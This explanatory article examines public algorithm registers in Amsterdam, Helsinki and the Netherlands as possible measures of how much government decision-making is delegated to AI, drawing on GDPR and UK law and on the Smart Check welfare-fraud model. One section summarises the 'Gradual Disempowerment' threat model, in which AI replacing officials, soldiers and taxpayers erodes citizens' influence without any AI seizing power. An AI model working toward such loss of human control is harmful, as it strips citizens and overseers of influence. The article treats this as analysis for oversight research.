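# Public registers of automated government decisions as measures of how much the state has delegated to AI

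## What it means for a state to pass decisions to a machine

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms or AI systems that public bodies use. Each entry gives the system's name, its purpose, the office in charge and often some description of the data. Lists that cover only AI are usually called AI registers or AI inventories. Amsterdam and Helsinki keep registers for their own city administrations, while the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States keep national ones. Registers are meant to support transparency and accountability by letting citizens and journalists find out which systems an office runs and whom to ask about them. In principle, comparing registers from year to year might also show how far decisions have moved from officials to software. This use is a proposal, not an established practice, and whether it works depends on what the registers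 contain.

Each entry in a register, called a record, usually describes one tool or one use of a tool. The schema is the set of fields that each record must contain. A scope rule determines which bodies and tools must appear in the register. Coverage is the share of systems in use that do appear.

Impact assessments and notices to individuals are easy to confuse with a register. Before a town starts using software to handle housing benefit claims, its staff may complete an impact assessment, which is a questionnaire or study that rates the risks and sets safeguards. An assessment can therefore exist for a system that never went live. Once the software is running, anyone can look it up in the register. The town may also send a claimant a notice that software played a part in her case, and claimants can receive such notices about systems that no register lists.

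### Cases and policies

Administrative delegation means passing decisions on individual cases, such as benefit claims, visas and inspections, to a system. Political delegation means passing on the decisions that come before any case, about goals, rules, priorities and budgets. It can happen even when a minister signs every decision. For example, a model might propose the income limit for housing benefit, and ministers might adopt its figure every year because nobody in the ministry could work out another.

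A state can hand machines much of the work of deciding cases but little of the work of writing rules, or the reverse. It might automate every claim under rules that parliament debated line by line, or keep a caseworker on every claim while a model writes the rules. A count of case-handling tools would not include that model. Some settings are hard to classify as either casework or rule-making. Whoever picks the risk score above which a claim goes to a fraud investigator is making policy about how many people to investigate, and that person may work for the supplier.

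### From sorting to deciding alone

Software can take over more or less of a benefit claim.

| What the software does with the claim | What remains for the official |
|---|---|
| Sorts it: complete claims go to one queue, odd ones to another | Decides every claim, queue by queue |
| Scores it: attaches a number for the risk of error or fraud | Reads the file and the score, then decides |
| Recommends a result: "refuse, income above the limit" | Approves the result or changes it |
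| Decides unless an official objects within, say, two days | May step in before the deadline |
| Decides alone and sends the letter | Sees the case only if the claimant complains |

The usual source for gradations of this sort is the scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. It has ten levels, from level 1, where the human does everything without help, to level 10, where the computer acts on its own and ignores the human. A recommendation that takes effect only when a person approves it is at level 5, and one that takes effect unless a person vetoes it within a limited time is at level 6. Parasuraman and colleagues also split a task into stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing, acting) and allow a different level at each, so an office might automate all of the analysis and none of the choice.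 They meant the model as a guide for designers choosing which functions to automate. Critics of such scales have pointed out a weakness that matters when measuring governments, which is that a single scale rests on the assumption that more automation always means less human control.

Sorting, scoring and recommending are decision support, meaning output that an official uses in deciding. A decision is automated when the system makes it without a person deciding the case, as when software settles a claim alone or settles it because nobody objected. The boundary is less firm than it looks in the table. An official with ten recommendations a day can read the files, but one with three hundred will mostly click "approve", so the same software in effect makes the decisions. The override rate, which is how often officials depart from what a system recommends, would help to tell these situations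 apart, and it depends on the office as much as on the software. Sorting can also matter more than it seems to, for example when a claimant whose rent is due is placed in a queue that takes four months.

### Where the law draws the line

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in the wording that the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted in 2023, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, decisions that a law authorises and explicit consent. Because of the word "solely", an organisation can easily avoid the rule by putting a person at the end of the process and calling the software an aid.

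In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved, an administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether a credit score is already a decision. SCHUFA calculates how likely a person is to meet payment commitments and passes the score to others, who then decide whether to deal with that person. The CJEU held that the score is a decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. In its own summary, the CJEU described such scoring as an automated individual decision that the GDPR prohibits in principle.

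The housing-benefit office can no longer settle the matter by saying "we only produce a score". The judgment dealt with credit and contracts, so applying it to public benefits is an inference, though a natural one. The Court also did not quantify "strongly". To apply the test to a whole administration, someone would have to find out from case files, rather than descriptions of software, how heavily each office relies on each score.

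The UK has changed its rules on automated decisions since leaving the EU. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not define "meaningful", but a workable reading is involvement by a person with the authority, information and time to reach a different result.

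Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in draft guidance that human involvement must be active and not a token gesture or "rubber stamp". The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital whose software sorts incoming patients by urgency. If the hospital acts on that ranking without meaningful human involvement, the triage is an automated decision, even though it would count only as sorting in the table above. A program that summarises a meeting would normally fall outside the rules, because a summary seldom has a legal or similarly significant effect on anyone.

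Organisations do not always classify their own tools correctly. The legal blog Inside Privacy reports that, in the ICO's work on recruitment, many employers called their tools decision support when the evidence suggested that no one was meaningfully involved. Most of those employers had no register to fill in, but a public body that completes its own record also has to classify its tools and may make the same mistake.

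The Act also changed the rules for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Emma Erskine-Fox, a lawyer at the firm TLT, describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive regime built on safeguards. Organisations must tell people about these decisions, let them make representations, and give them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. While the bill was before Parliament, the legal charity Public Law Project argued in *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the clause would remove an existing right not to have computers make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, except where the decisions use sensitive data.

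Whatever its merits, the change could distort measures of how much the state has delegated to machines. Agencies have less reason to describe their software as decision support when automated decisions are permitted than when they are prohibited, so some may relabel tools that work exactly as before. The Act also sets a second test for the intelligence services, under which processing is "entirely automated" only if it gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. Processing would not meet that definition even if nobody ever used the opportunity, so the same program could count as automated in a benefits office but not in an intelligence agency.

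### Why anyone would want the figure

Parliaments, auditors and courts have an everyday reason to want to know how many decisions software makes, because someone has to answer for the mistakes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a more far-reaching reason. It hypothesizes that as AI replaces human participation, people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any AI system seizing power.

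Citizens influence governments by voting, but governments also depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and apply the laws as officials. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence does more than elections to keep states responsive. They point to rentier states, which get their income from oil or similar sources and can be less attentive to people they do not tax. Human officials also matter because they have discretion when they apply rules and can refuse orders.

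AI could reduce the state's dependence on people at each of these points. If AI systems produce much of the economy's output, the state's revenue comes from them. Automated surveillance and weapons leave fewer people who could refuse an order. Software that drafts, interprets and applies the law leaves fewer officials with discretion. This can happen without anyone planning it, because governments adopt the technology to keep up with rival states, because it is faster than clerks and cheaper in the long run, and because it does not take bribes or build its own power base.

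A state that delegates decisions to AI might look well governed for a long time. Crime and petty corruption could fall and services could speed up, while elections go on as before. But politicians would also be asking AI systems which laws to pass and how to word them, and anyone who wanted to check the administration's reasoning would need more AI. A state that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to give way to them, and in the most extreme case it treats them as an inconvenience to manage. If so, processing times and error rates are poor measures of how delegation affects citizens, because they could improve while citizens lose influence.

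This argument rests on incentives and analogy. Its best historical evidence, the rentier state, shows what happens when governments stop needing taxpayers, but not what happens when they stop needing clerks. A register of administrative tools would bear on one part of the argument, the role of the officials who apply the law, but would not cover the tax base.

Kulveit and colleagues call for measurement but concede that it is difficult, because there is often no outside reference point for how well a system serves people. For the economy, they suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. For the state, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in legal processes, policy formation and security, and how far democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. They do not list the fraction of public decisions that AI systems make,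 which is the figure registers might supply. Others have since proposed formal models and indices of lost influence.

Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice machines replacing humans and stop it. They reply that pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. A government may try to protect human work, but companies that gain from replacing workers will spend some of the gain on influencing government and public opinion, and will become richer and more influential as a result. This is a persuasive account of why people might fail to act together, but it is weaker as an argument that they would fail to notice. A published figure could help them notice, even if it didn't change the incentives.

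*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) instead disputes the assumption in such scenarios that AI progress continues without interruption. A yearly figure would be useful here too, since it could show delegation stalling or reversing.

### Delegation as a problem of control

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) starts from principal-agent theory, which deals with what happens when one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, and cannot fully observe what the agent does. A legislature and its bureaucracy are a standard example. Software fits the agent's role imperfectly, because it has no interests of its own and cannot slack off. Its output can still differ from what the office wanted if the training data are biased or the objective is badly specified. The theory also assumes that the principal dictates the terms, whereas a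 government often accepts what a vendor sells and may later lack the staff to take the work back.

Wuttke and colleagues derive three tensions from this. Assessability is whether the office can understand how the system arrives at its results. Dependency is whether the office could still reverse the delegation after losing its own expertise. Contestability is whether people can challenge a result and have it corrected. The housing-benefit office might do well on assessability but badly on dependency if its program is simple and fully explicable but no one there remembers how to assess a claim by hand. They call the overall danger "failure by success", because early gains in efficiency encourage wider use before the loss of control becomes visible.

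To see how the public responds, the researchers recruited 1,201 people in the UK from an online panel, with quotas for sex, age and political affiliation, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant read three scenarios, about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail risk assessment, each in a randomly chosen version. In one version, officials did the work. In another, AI handled routine tasks and brought clear benefits. The remaining versions described the same benefits and added a paragraph about dependency, contestability or assessability.

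Describing only the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but also increased people's sense of losing control by 0.36 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Adding a paragraph about risk lowered trust below its level in the version with human officials and raised the sense of losing control from 4.14 to between 5.36 and 5.43. Depending on the risk, 65.6% to 70.5% of participants then wanted the state to use less AI.

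The large effects are less surprising, since people who read a warning became warier. No version included a matching warning about human officials, who can also be hard to understand and to appeal against. The result for people who read only about benefits is more interesting, because their trust and sense of control moved in opposite directions without any warning. A government that tracked only satisfaction with its services would have counted this as a success. But the experiment measured how people feel about hypothetical scenarios, and Wuttke and colleagues suggest that policy research might trace the state's actual dependency on AI.

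### What an indicator needs

Tracking delegation over time requires an indicator, a figure computed the same way every year. The indicator first needs a stable unit, but registers count tools or uses of tools, not decisions. One record may cover a program that sorts forty letters a week, while another covers a program that settles every housing-benefit claim in the country. If an agency splits one system into three records, the count for that system triples even though the agency has delegated nothing more.

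Anyone using a register to measure delegation also needs to know what share of the systems in use it lists. Suppose a register grows from 100 records to 200. Offices may have bought 100 new systems, or they may have finally reported systems they had for years, so the increase alone does not show that automation has grown. A register with low coverage can still be useful if someone can say how low the coverage is and whether the missing systems resemble the listed ones.

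Measuring how much the state has delegated also requires the total number of decisions of each kind, including those that officials take without software. Ten thousand automated refusals might be nearly all the refusals in one city but a tiny fraction of those in a national tax office. These totals can be very large. Wuttke and colleagues cite an estimate of around one billion small transactions a year in routine British government services. With the total, an analyst could calculate a delegation share, which is the proportion of all decisions of one kind that a system settles, weighted by how little people change its output.

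Finally, figures from different years have to be comparable. The unit, the scope rule and the definition of an automated decision must stay the same, or someone must recalculate the earlier figures whenever one of them changes. The law does not guarantee this. Article 22D of the UK GDPR allows the Secretary of State to specify in regulations that certain kinds of case do, or do not, have meaningful human involvement. With Parliament's approval, a minister could therefore reduce the recorded number of automated decisions without any office changing how it handles claims.

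## Amsterdam and Helsinki: the first city registers

Amsterdam and Helsinki were the first cities in the world to open public registers of the AI systems in their services, announcing both on 28 September 2020. Saidot, a Finnish company that makes tools for explaining AI systems, developed both registers, according to The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers*. Helsinki began with five entries, which covered a library system for managing materials and chatbots that recommended books or answered questions about pregnancy, health or parking (Wray, 2020, *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems*). Amsterdam began with three, for software that monitored parking, sorted residents' complaints about public space, and ranked reports of suspected illegal holiday lets for investigation.

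In *Public AI Registers*, the white paper that accompanied the launch, Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio (2020) wrote that the registers should give every citizen understandable, up-to-date information about how algorithms affect their lives, and a way to respond to it. Officials would document the choices and assumptions behind each system from its development until its retirement. Haataja and colleagues presented the register as a foundation for finding a remedy for harmful algorithms, not as the remedy itself. Aik van Eemeren, Amsterdam's head of public technology, went further and promised that the register would eventually include all the city's algorithms, according to Strategic Finance's *Opening a Window on Government AI*.

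The white paper also gives a rough count of all the AI projects under way in the two cities, which is rarely available for a register. There were more than thirty, so the eight register entries covered about a quarter of them at best. The registers may have covered a larger share of the systems in use, because the cities listed only systems that had reached at least a pilot, and some of the thirty projects may have been at an earlier stage.

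### The fields, and one record

Haataja and colleagues proposed eight groups of fields, plus references to documents such as supplier contracts and audit reports. Amsterdam's record for Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, shows what a city enters in practice. The record, titled *Researchworthiness*, is now in the Dutch national Algorithm Register and follows the national headings, but it covers much of the same information.

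| Field | What the white paper asks for | What Amsterdam entered for Smart Check |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | Goal, uses, people affected, how the system works | Helps staff pick out applications that need investigation |
| Accountability | Departments, contact person, suppliers | Two departments and a general email address, no supplier |
| Datasets | Training data and data in use | Historical data for training; address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits in use |
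| Data processing | Type of model, measures of performance | 15 data points, but no model type or performance figures |
| Non-discrimination | Tests for bias, involvement of affected people | A claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process; nothing on involvement |
| Human oversight | Where people can intervene, their skills and training | Several employees handle a flagged application in turn, with training and work instructions |
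| Risks | Known risks, safeguards, assessments | Names of the assessments and a link to one, but no list of risks |
| Explainability | Reasons for particular outcomes | A claim that staff can see which data led to a label |

On human oversight, the city writes "There is no automated decision-making" (in the record's English translation) and adds that the algorithm only gives advice. An enforcement employee first checks whether a flagged application is worth investigating. A second employee investigates, and a third, from another department, decides whether to pay the benefit. Staff can also refer applications that the model did not flag.

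All of this concerns the decision to pay. The model did take over staff work in a separate decision, the choice of whom to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which sets out the methods of a 2025 press investigation, describes Smart Check as a replica of the first screening by staff that fully replaced it during the pilot. A flag did not mean a refusal, but it allowed investigators to request the applicant's bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their home. The record does not give an override rate, meaning how often the enforcement employee dismissed a flag. The white paper's fields do not ask for this rate or for the number of cases a system handles.

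### The dispute over what the cities listed

The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the registers within weeks of their launch, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*. He liked how ordinary the eight entries were. In his view, they presented AI as a utility that a city could run under its existing rules, and other services and cities could easily join. He also argued that it does not matter whether anyone reads the registers, because officials act better when someone might be watching. But he cautioned that openness might not be enough to create trust, and he wanted residents to help plan AI services instead of only commenting on finished ones.

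Cath and Jansen (2021) replied in *Dutch Comfort*, drawing on their fieldwork in the Netherlands. They still counted eight entries, which they called "largely uncontentious", and found none on welfare or law enforcement, where algorithms had done the most harm. Registration was voluntary, and they doubted that the cities would ever add their most sensitive systems. They pointed to a national system for detecting welfare fraud that a Dutch court had ruled against and about which the government had disclosed little. They argued that a register of harmless tools could make AI in government seem normal and give a false impression of oversight, which they called "ethics theater".

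"Uncontentious" fits a library chatbot better than software that estimates how likely someone is to be renting out a home illegally. The missing police systems are also weaker evidence of reluctance to disclose than the missing welfare systems, because, as Cath and Jansen point out, Amsterdam's register covered only systems that the municipality housed. It left out police trials of facial recognition and private firms' scanning cars, regardless of how willing the city was to list its own tools.

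Floridi's claim about watching has some indirect support. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) summarises a study by Nieuwenhuizen, who found that registration made Dutch civil servants consider whether a system was justified and what its legal basis was. But filling in the form could have that effect even if they expected nobody to read it. The effect also doesn't extend to systems that an office never registers.

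Selective listing distorts measurement more than low coverage alone. Suppose a city runs twenty chatbots and four fraud-detection models, but lists only ten of the chatbots. An analyst who knew that the register covered ten of the twenty-four systems could scale the count up to the right total. The estimate would still include no fraud-detection models, so it would understate delegation where mistakes harm people most.

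Between January and August 2021, Amsterdam removed two entries from its register, including one for a camera system that checked whether people kept 1.5 metres apart during the pandemic. That page stayed online but no longer appeared on the register's homepage, and Cath and Jansen could not find out why. A drop in the number of entries may therefore mean that a city has stopped using a system, or only that it has stopped listing it.

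### Smart Check as a test

Welfare is a fair test of Cath and Jansen's prediction, because Amsterdam pays these benefits itself and a fraud model would fall within its register's scope. With Smart Check, the city hoped to investigate fewer applicants, find more genuine problems among those it investigated, and treat vulnerable groups fairly. It also consulted the Participatieraad, a citizen council on work and income, which gave input on the algorithm's design and use, according to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024).

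The model was an explainable boosting machine, an algorithm designed to let people see how it reaches a score. It combined 15 characteristics of an application into a risk score, and applications scoring above 0.56 were sent for further investigation. The city trained it on past investigations, so the model could learn any bias in how staff had chosen and judged those cases. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff had flagged only about 7% of the wider beneficiary population.

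Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The city judged fairness by the false positive share, which is the proportion of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged. In figures that Lighthouse Reports obtained for the original model, this was 17.68% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% for Dutch ones. But the false discovery rate, which is the proportion of flags that are wrong, was lower for non-Dutch applicants, at 33.33% compared with 39.60% for Dutch ones. The record's claim of more equal treatment therefore depends on the choice of measure, which the record omits.

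The city then reweighted the training data by nationality, which removed much of the bias against applicants with a migration background, and piloted the model on all incoming applications. In the pilot, the bias reversed, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. Women were also 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Investigations mostly increased, but the chance that one would find a real problem barely changed. In late November 2023, the city announced it was shelving the project.

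Amsterdam did register Smart Check, which counts against the strongest form of Cath and Jansen's prediction. The date of registration is harder to establish because the record has no date of first publication and its start date field is empty. The text describes the pilot as under way and its outcome as still to come, so the city probably wrote it around mid-2023, but that doesn't prove residents could read it then. The record dates the pilot to April to July 2023, whereas Lighthouse Reports puts it in June to August. Perhaps the schedule slipped and nobody corrected the entry.

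The city last changed the record on 10 September 2025, almost two years after it dropped the model. The record lists Smart Check as out of use, with an end date of September 2023, but gives no pilot results and no reason for stopping. It still contains the claims made before the pilot, in the present tense, including one that the model is better than staff at judging which applications to investigate. A reader in 2026 could learn that Amsterdam once had such a system, but would be misled about how it performed.

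We can also infer little about other cities from one listed fraud model. In Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the reporters recall their surprise when Amsterdam immediately handed over everything they had requested, after months or years of obstruction elsewhere. The city was then confident it had designed a fair system. A government that would rather not defend its model has less reason to publish a record of it.

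### What outsiders could learn from a record

A register might still help measure delegation if informed readers could tell from a record how much a system really decides. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined this using the register of an unnamed Dutch city, which listed 18 systems in use and two retired ones. The researchers chose Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and gives caseworkers a recommendation.

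Eight people took part: four municipal employees, two researchers from a municipal ombudsman's office, and one adviser from each of two civil society organisations. The study's researchers interviewed the municipal employees, then drew a preliminary map of Avola and the bodies that oversee it. The outside participants then discussed the register entry in a workshop. After that, six of the eight participants corrected and extended the map in three-hour workshops, held separately for municipal and outside participants. The study's researchers used the results to analyse how safeguards might fail.

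Participants could learn from the record which data Avola used, which laws it applied, how to complain, and that a caseworker made the final decision. They could also see that the city had completed assessments of data protection and fundamental rights, but not what the assessments had found, who had carried them out, or whether they applied to the current version. The civil society participants could not tell what type of algorithm Avola was.

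One civil society participant observed that the record stressed the caseworker's discretion but could not convey the conditions in which caseworkers used it, which is the most important gap for judging delegation. A caseworker might be short of time, and might have to justify in writing any departure from Avola's recommendation, with quality-assurance staff checking the reasons. Those conditions would make it easier to accept the recommendation than to reject it. An ombudsman researcher said that the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

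When de Troya and colleagues read the internal fundamental rights assessment, they found that the city did not track error rates. Staff had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The study is small, covers one tool and included no caseworkers or applicants, and the failures it describes are scenarios, not events the researchers observed. Even so, a more detailed public record could not supply error figures if the city has none.

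### The registers in 2026

Amsterdam's records now appear in the national Algorithm Register, which opened in December 2022. Besides Smart Check, they include software for detecting illegal holiday lets, which was one of the three entries from 2020, and a system that counts pedestrians to manage crowds. Both are out of use. The city changed these two records within minutes of the Smart Check record on 10 September 2025, which suggests a bulk update rather than a fresh review of each system. *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025) uses the national register to study how the ten largest Dutch municipalities, including Amsterdam, comply with the GDPR.

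Amsterdam's register had three entries in 2021 and Helsinki's had five. The current totals are uncertain, and it is unclear whether Amsterdam still keeps its own register alongside the national one. The format has since spread to Scotland, which built its register on the same platform, and nine cities have worked on a shared standard through the Eurocities network.

The move complicates comparisons over time, because a system that leaves a city's register may have reappeared in the national one. Without a start date for Smart Check, an analyst also cannot tell which year to start counting it. And a count gives equal weight to Amsterdam's Algorithm Register entries for the statistical model that values all of the city's real estate every year and for a pilot of a few months.

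## The Dutch national algorithm register

The Dutch national register grew out of the childcare benefits scandal. Over more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many of them to repay all the benefits they had received, sometimes over a missing signature. Officials used a risk-scoring model to help choose which applications to examine, and having a non-Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

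The model only scored applications, and officials stopped the payments. The model therefore counted as decision support, and a tally of automated decisions would have left it out.

The MP Jesse Klaver responded to the scandal with a motion. The government launched the register partly because of that motion, according to *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), an interior ministry letter to parliament. The register opened in December 2022, although the letter dates the launch to the start of that year.

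MPs soon complained that public bodies were slow to fill the register. In June 2023, Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz proposed a motion asking ministries to register new high-risk AI systems straight away. In February 2025, a motion by Jesse Six Dijkstra asked every ministry for a plan to register the algorithms that affect citizens or organisations. The ministries' replies are the best source on how much central government still had to register.

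### Deadlines without a legal duty

Public bodies still appear to have no legal duty to register their algorithms. A parliamentary committee asked the government in January 2025 to explore one. In September, the state secretary for the interior answered that it was not (yet) time for such a duty and that he preferred to strengthen supervision. His ministry was turning its guidance on responsible algorithm use into norms that an independent IT auditor could check. The board of each public body would answer to its elected council for the audit result, and national regulators would build on that. He also asked the Auditdienst Rijk, central government's auditor, to test the quality and completeness of the register's records.

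The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), had already called for a legal duty when the register reached about 1,000 records. In a statement that PrivacyWeb republished, the AP argued that the pioneering phase was over and that most public bodies were still falling short.

Auditing the register would be more useful for measuring delegation than making registration a legal duty. A legal duty would probably bring in more records, but it would not reveal how many were still missing. An auditor could estimate that number by comparing the register with the software that offices actually run, even if registration stayed voluntary.

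The government that took office in 2026 repeated a promise that central government would register its risk-selection algorithms, which pick out people or companies for closer checks, by the end of that year. The promise appears in *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), a letter of 10 July from the economic affairs and interior ministries. The letter does not announce a legal duty to register. Also by the end of 2026, central government bodies that use personal data for automated risk selection must say so in their privacy statements. Whether they must also tell individuals in the decision itself depends on a study of algorithmic decisions under general administrative law, which the government expected to finish in 2026.

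Some ministries nevertheless write that they are "obliged" to publish certain algorithms. This obligation comes from agreements between ministries and from parliamentary motions, and it has exceptions.

### What the publication standard asks

Every record follows a template, the publication standard. Version 1.0 dates from December 2023 and became compulsory for new records in February 2024, according to the Algorithm Register's *Release notes* (2024). Public bodies may still edit older records in earlier versions of the template, so two records can contain different information just because one is older.

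The human intervention field comes closest to measuring delegation. In it, an office describes in its own words how staff can check or correct the output. An office can truthfully write that an employee takes the final decision, as Amsterdam did for Smart Check, without saying how often employees override the system. An analyst could read all the answers and place each system on a scale from sorting to deciding alone, but the result would measure what offices claim about their staff and would be hard to repeat consistently each year.

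Offices also describe a system's purpose and impact in free text. Readers can learn from this whether the system affects welfare payments or parking permits, but the standard has no separate field for the number of cases the system processes.

The legal basis could be more useful for measurement than the description of impact. If a record cites the law on welfare benefits, an analyst knows what kind of decision the system is used for and can look for official statistics on how many such decisions municipalities make each year. That total would be the denominator for the share of decisions delegated, but the analyst would still need the numerator. The legal basis might also show whether a law authorises automated decisions, which is one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

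A record's status shows whether a system is in development, in use or out of use. Anyone counting systems has to filter on this field, because the register keeps records for abandoned tools such as Smart Check. The start date should show when use began. It is the best field for telling new automation from old automation that an office has only just reported, but Amsterdam left it blank for Smart Check.

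The impact assessment field is often blank too. In a spring 2026 copy of the Algorithm Register, it was blank in seven of the ten most recently changed records, including the only one of the ten for a high-risk system. The other three listed a data protection assessment, but none listed a human rights assessment. The AP had found human rights assessments for only 5% of registered algorithms. In late 2025, Eddie van Marum, then the state secretary, promised to tell parliament by the end of 2026 whether the government would make these assessments more binding.

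### Categories of risk, not of automation

The finance ministry set out four categories in *Brief van de Minister en de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2025). Three of them appear in the Algorithm Register, whose *Dashboard* (2026) shows how many records each contained on 5 June 2026. The examples below come from the ten recent records.

| Category | What belongs in it | Records | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
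| A: high-risk AI system | AI that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk | 41 | Software that recommends job candidates to recruiters |
| B: impactful algorithm | Algorithms that affect citizens or organisations, with or without AI | 653 | A decision tree that helps the health inspectorate prioritise new care providers |
| C: other algorithm | Algorithms that a body publishes for other reasons | 757 | Software that writes a record of objection hearings |
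| D: exempt | Algorithms to which an exception applies | – | – |

More than half of the records are therefore in a category that nobody has to publish. (The three figures add up to 1,451, one more than the dashboard's own total.)

The categories don't rank systems by how much of a decision they automate. The recruitment software is high-risk even though it only makes recommendations. A simple rule that awards or reclaims a benefit without an official reviewing the case may contain no AI, and would then count only as impactful. An analyst who treated category A as the most automated part of government would therefore rank the recruitment software above the benefit rule. The AP cited such rules as a reason for keeping a national register alongside the EU's database of high-risk AI.

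The finance ministry reported that the tax authority, customs and the agency that now pays childcare benefit had no category A algorithms, so an analyst who counted only that category would find none at these bodies. Together, the three had identified 158 algorithms or groups of algorithms in category B.

The AP found that organisations often mislabel AI systems as ordinary algorithms, according to MLex's summary, *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). If public bodies correct those labels, the number of systems listed as high-risk could rise even if no new ones come into use.

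The register's categories fit political delegation poorly. The ten recent records include BRUTUS, a traffic model that predicts bicycle flows and calculates the effects of policy plans. The Centraal Planbureau, whose economic models inform the national budget, has no algorithms in any category and expects to have none in the coming years, according to the economic affairs ministry's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). Because the register does not cover the models behind national economic forecasts, a count of records under the present scope rule would reveal very little about how far models shape policy. The government asked Leiden University for a scientific standard for models and algorithms, but the researchers recommended an aid to reflection and discussion rather than a uniform standard.

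### How much is missing

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and performance, counted 433 AI systems at 70 central government bodies in October 2024. Only 5% of them were in the national algorithm register.

The ministries' letters of mid-2025 contain newer figures. The table below covers only the algorithms that each body itself placed in category A or B.

| Body | Algorithms due for publication | Published by mid-2025 |
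|---|---|---|
| Justice and asylum ministries, with their agencies | 32 | 14 |
| Tax authority | 84 | 35 |
| Customs | 48 | 48 |
| Benefits agency | 26 (groups) | 5 |
| Institute for mining damage | 6 | 4 |
| National Coordinator Groningen, for earthquake repairs | 4 | 1 |

Together these bodies had published 107 records for 200 algorithms or groups of algorithms, a little over half. Excluding customs, which had finished, the proportion was about two-fifths. The agency responsible for the benefits involved in the scandal was among the furthest behind. It blamed a shortage of staff and the development of new algorithms, and planned to finish in 2026.

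The 5% and the more than 50% are shares of different sets of systems, so they don't show how much coverage rose in under a year. The Court of Audit counted AI systems, whether or not the ministries had agreed to publish them, while the table leaves out category C and includes simple algorithms without AI. The bodies also drew up their own lists, so any algorithm an office overlooked is missing from both columns, which makes the proportion too high.

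*Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025) reported 32 algorithms due for publication and 32 records in the register for the justice and asylum ministries. These figures are especially easy to misread because they match by coincidence. 18 of the records were voluntary category C entries, and only 3 of the 10 high-risk systems had been through the process. *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2025) lists three records for the infrastructure ministry, all voluntary. The ministry planned to publish at least one impactful algorithm in 2025 and the rest by 2026.

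The number of records also depends on how each body groups its algorithms. The tax authority had dealt with 39 of its 84 algorithms, but combined some of them and ended up with 35 records. Another body might have published the same software as 39 records, or as ten.

A public body can also follow the agreements while leaving most of its algorithms out of the register. The competition regulator had around 50 algorithms in categories C and D. It had published two and expected to publish 10 to 20 more. It was publishing category C algorithms voluntarily, to show that it used data responsibly. If a few more regulators did the same, they could add hundreds of records.

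Some omissions are deliberate. Public bodies may withhold details of a risk-selection algorithm if fraudsters could exploit them, and the justice ministry's agencies keep an internal list of algorithms that they cannot fully publish, for instance because that would harm criminal investigations. These exceptions are justified, but they apply most often to systems that choose whom to investigate, the sensitive kind that Cath and Jansen doubted the cities would ever list. If auditors could publish only the number of entries on the internal lists, analysts could at least correct the total.

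Nieuwenhuizen's 2024 study of the register found that over half of the municipalities had registered nothing. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) reported the same in 2025. It also found that more than three-quarters of independent administrative bodies, which carry out public tasks outside ministers' direct control, had no records in the register.

Coverage has since improved. In June 2026, 194 of the 342 municipalities on the dashboard had at least one record. Of the other 148, 89 had joined the register without publishing anything, including Maastricht and Zwolle. Only two of the 25 regional health services had published.

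The number of records is a poor measure of how much a municipality automates. Amsterdam, Utrecht, The Hague and Rotterdam had 185 of the 899 municipal records, which might reflect their size. But Asten, a small municipality in Brabant, had 13 records, while Eindhoven, the province's largest city, had 6. This is probably because someone in Asten took the task seriously, not because Asten has automated twice as much as Eindhoven.

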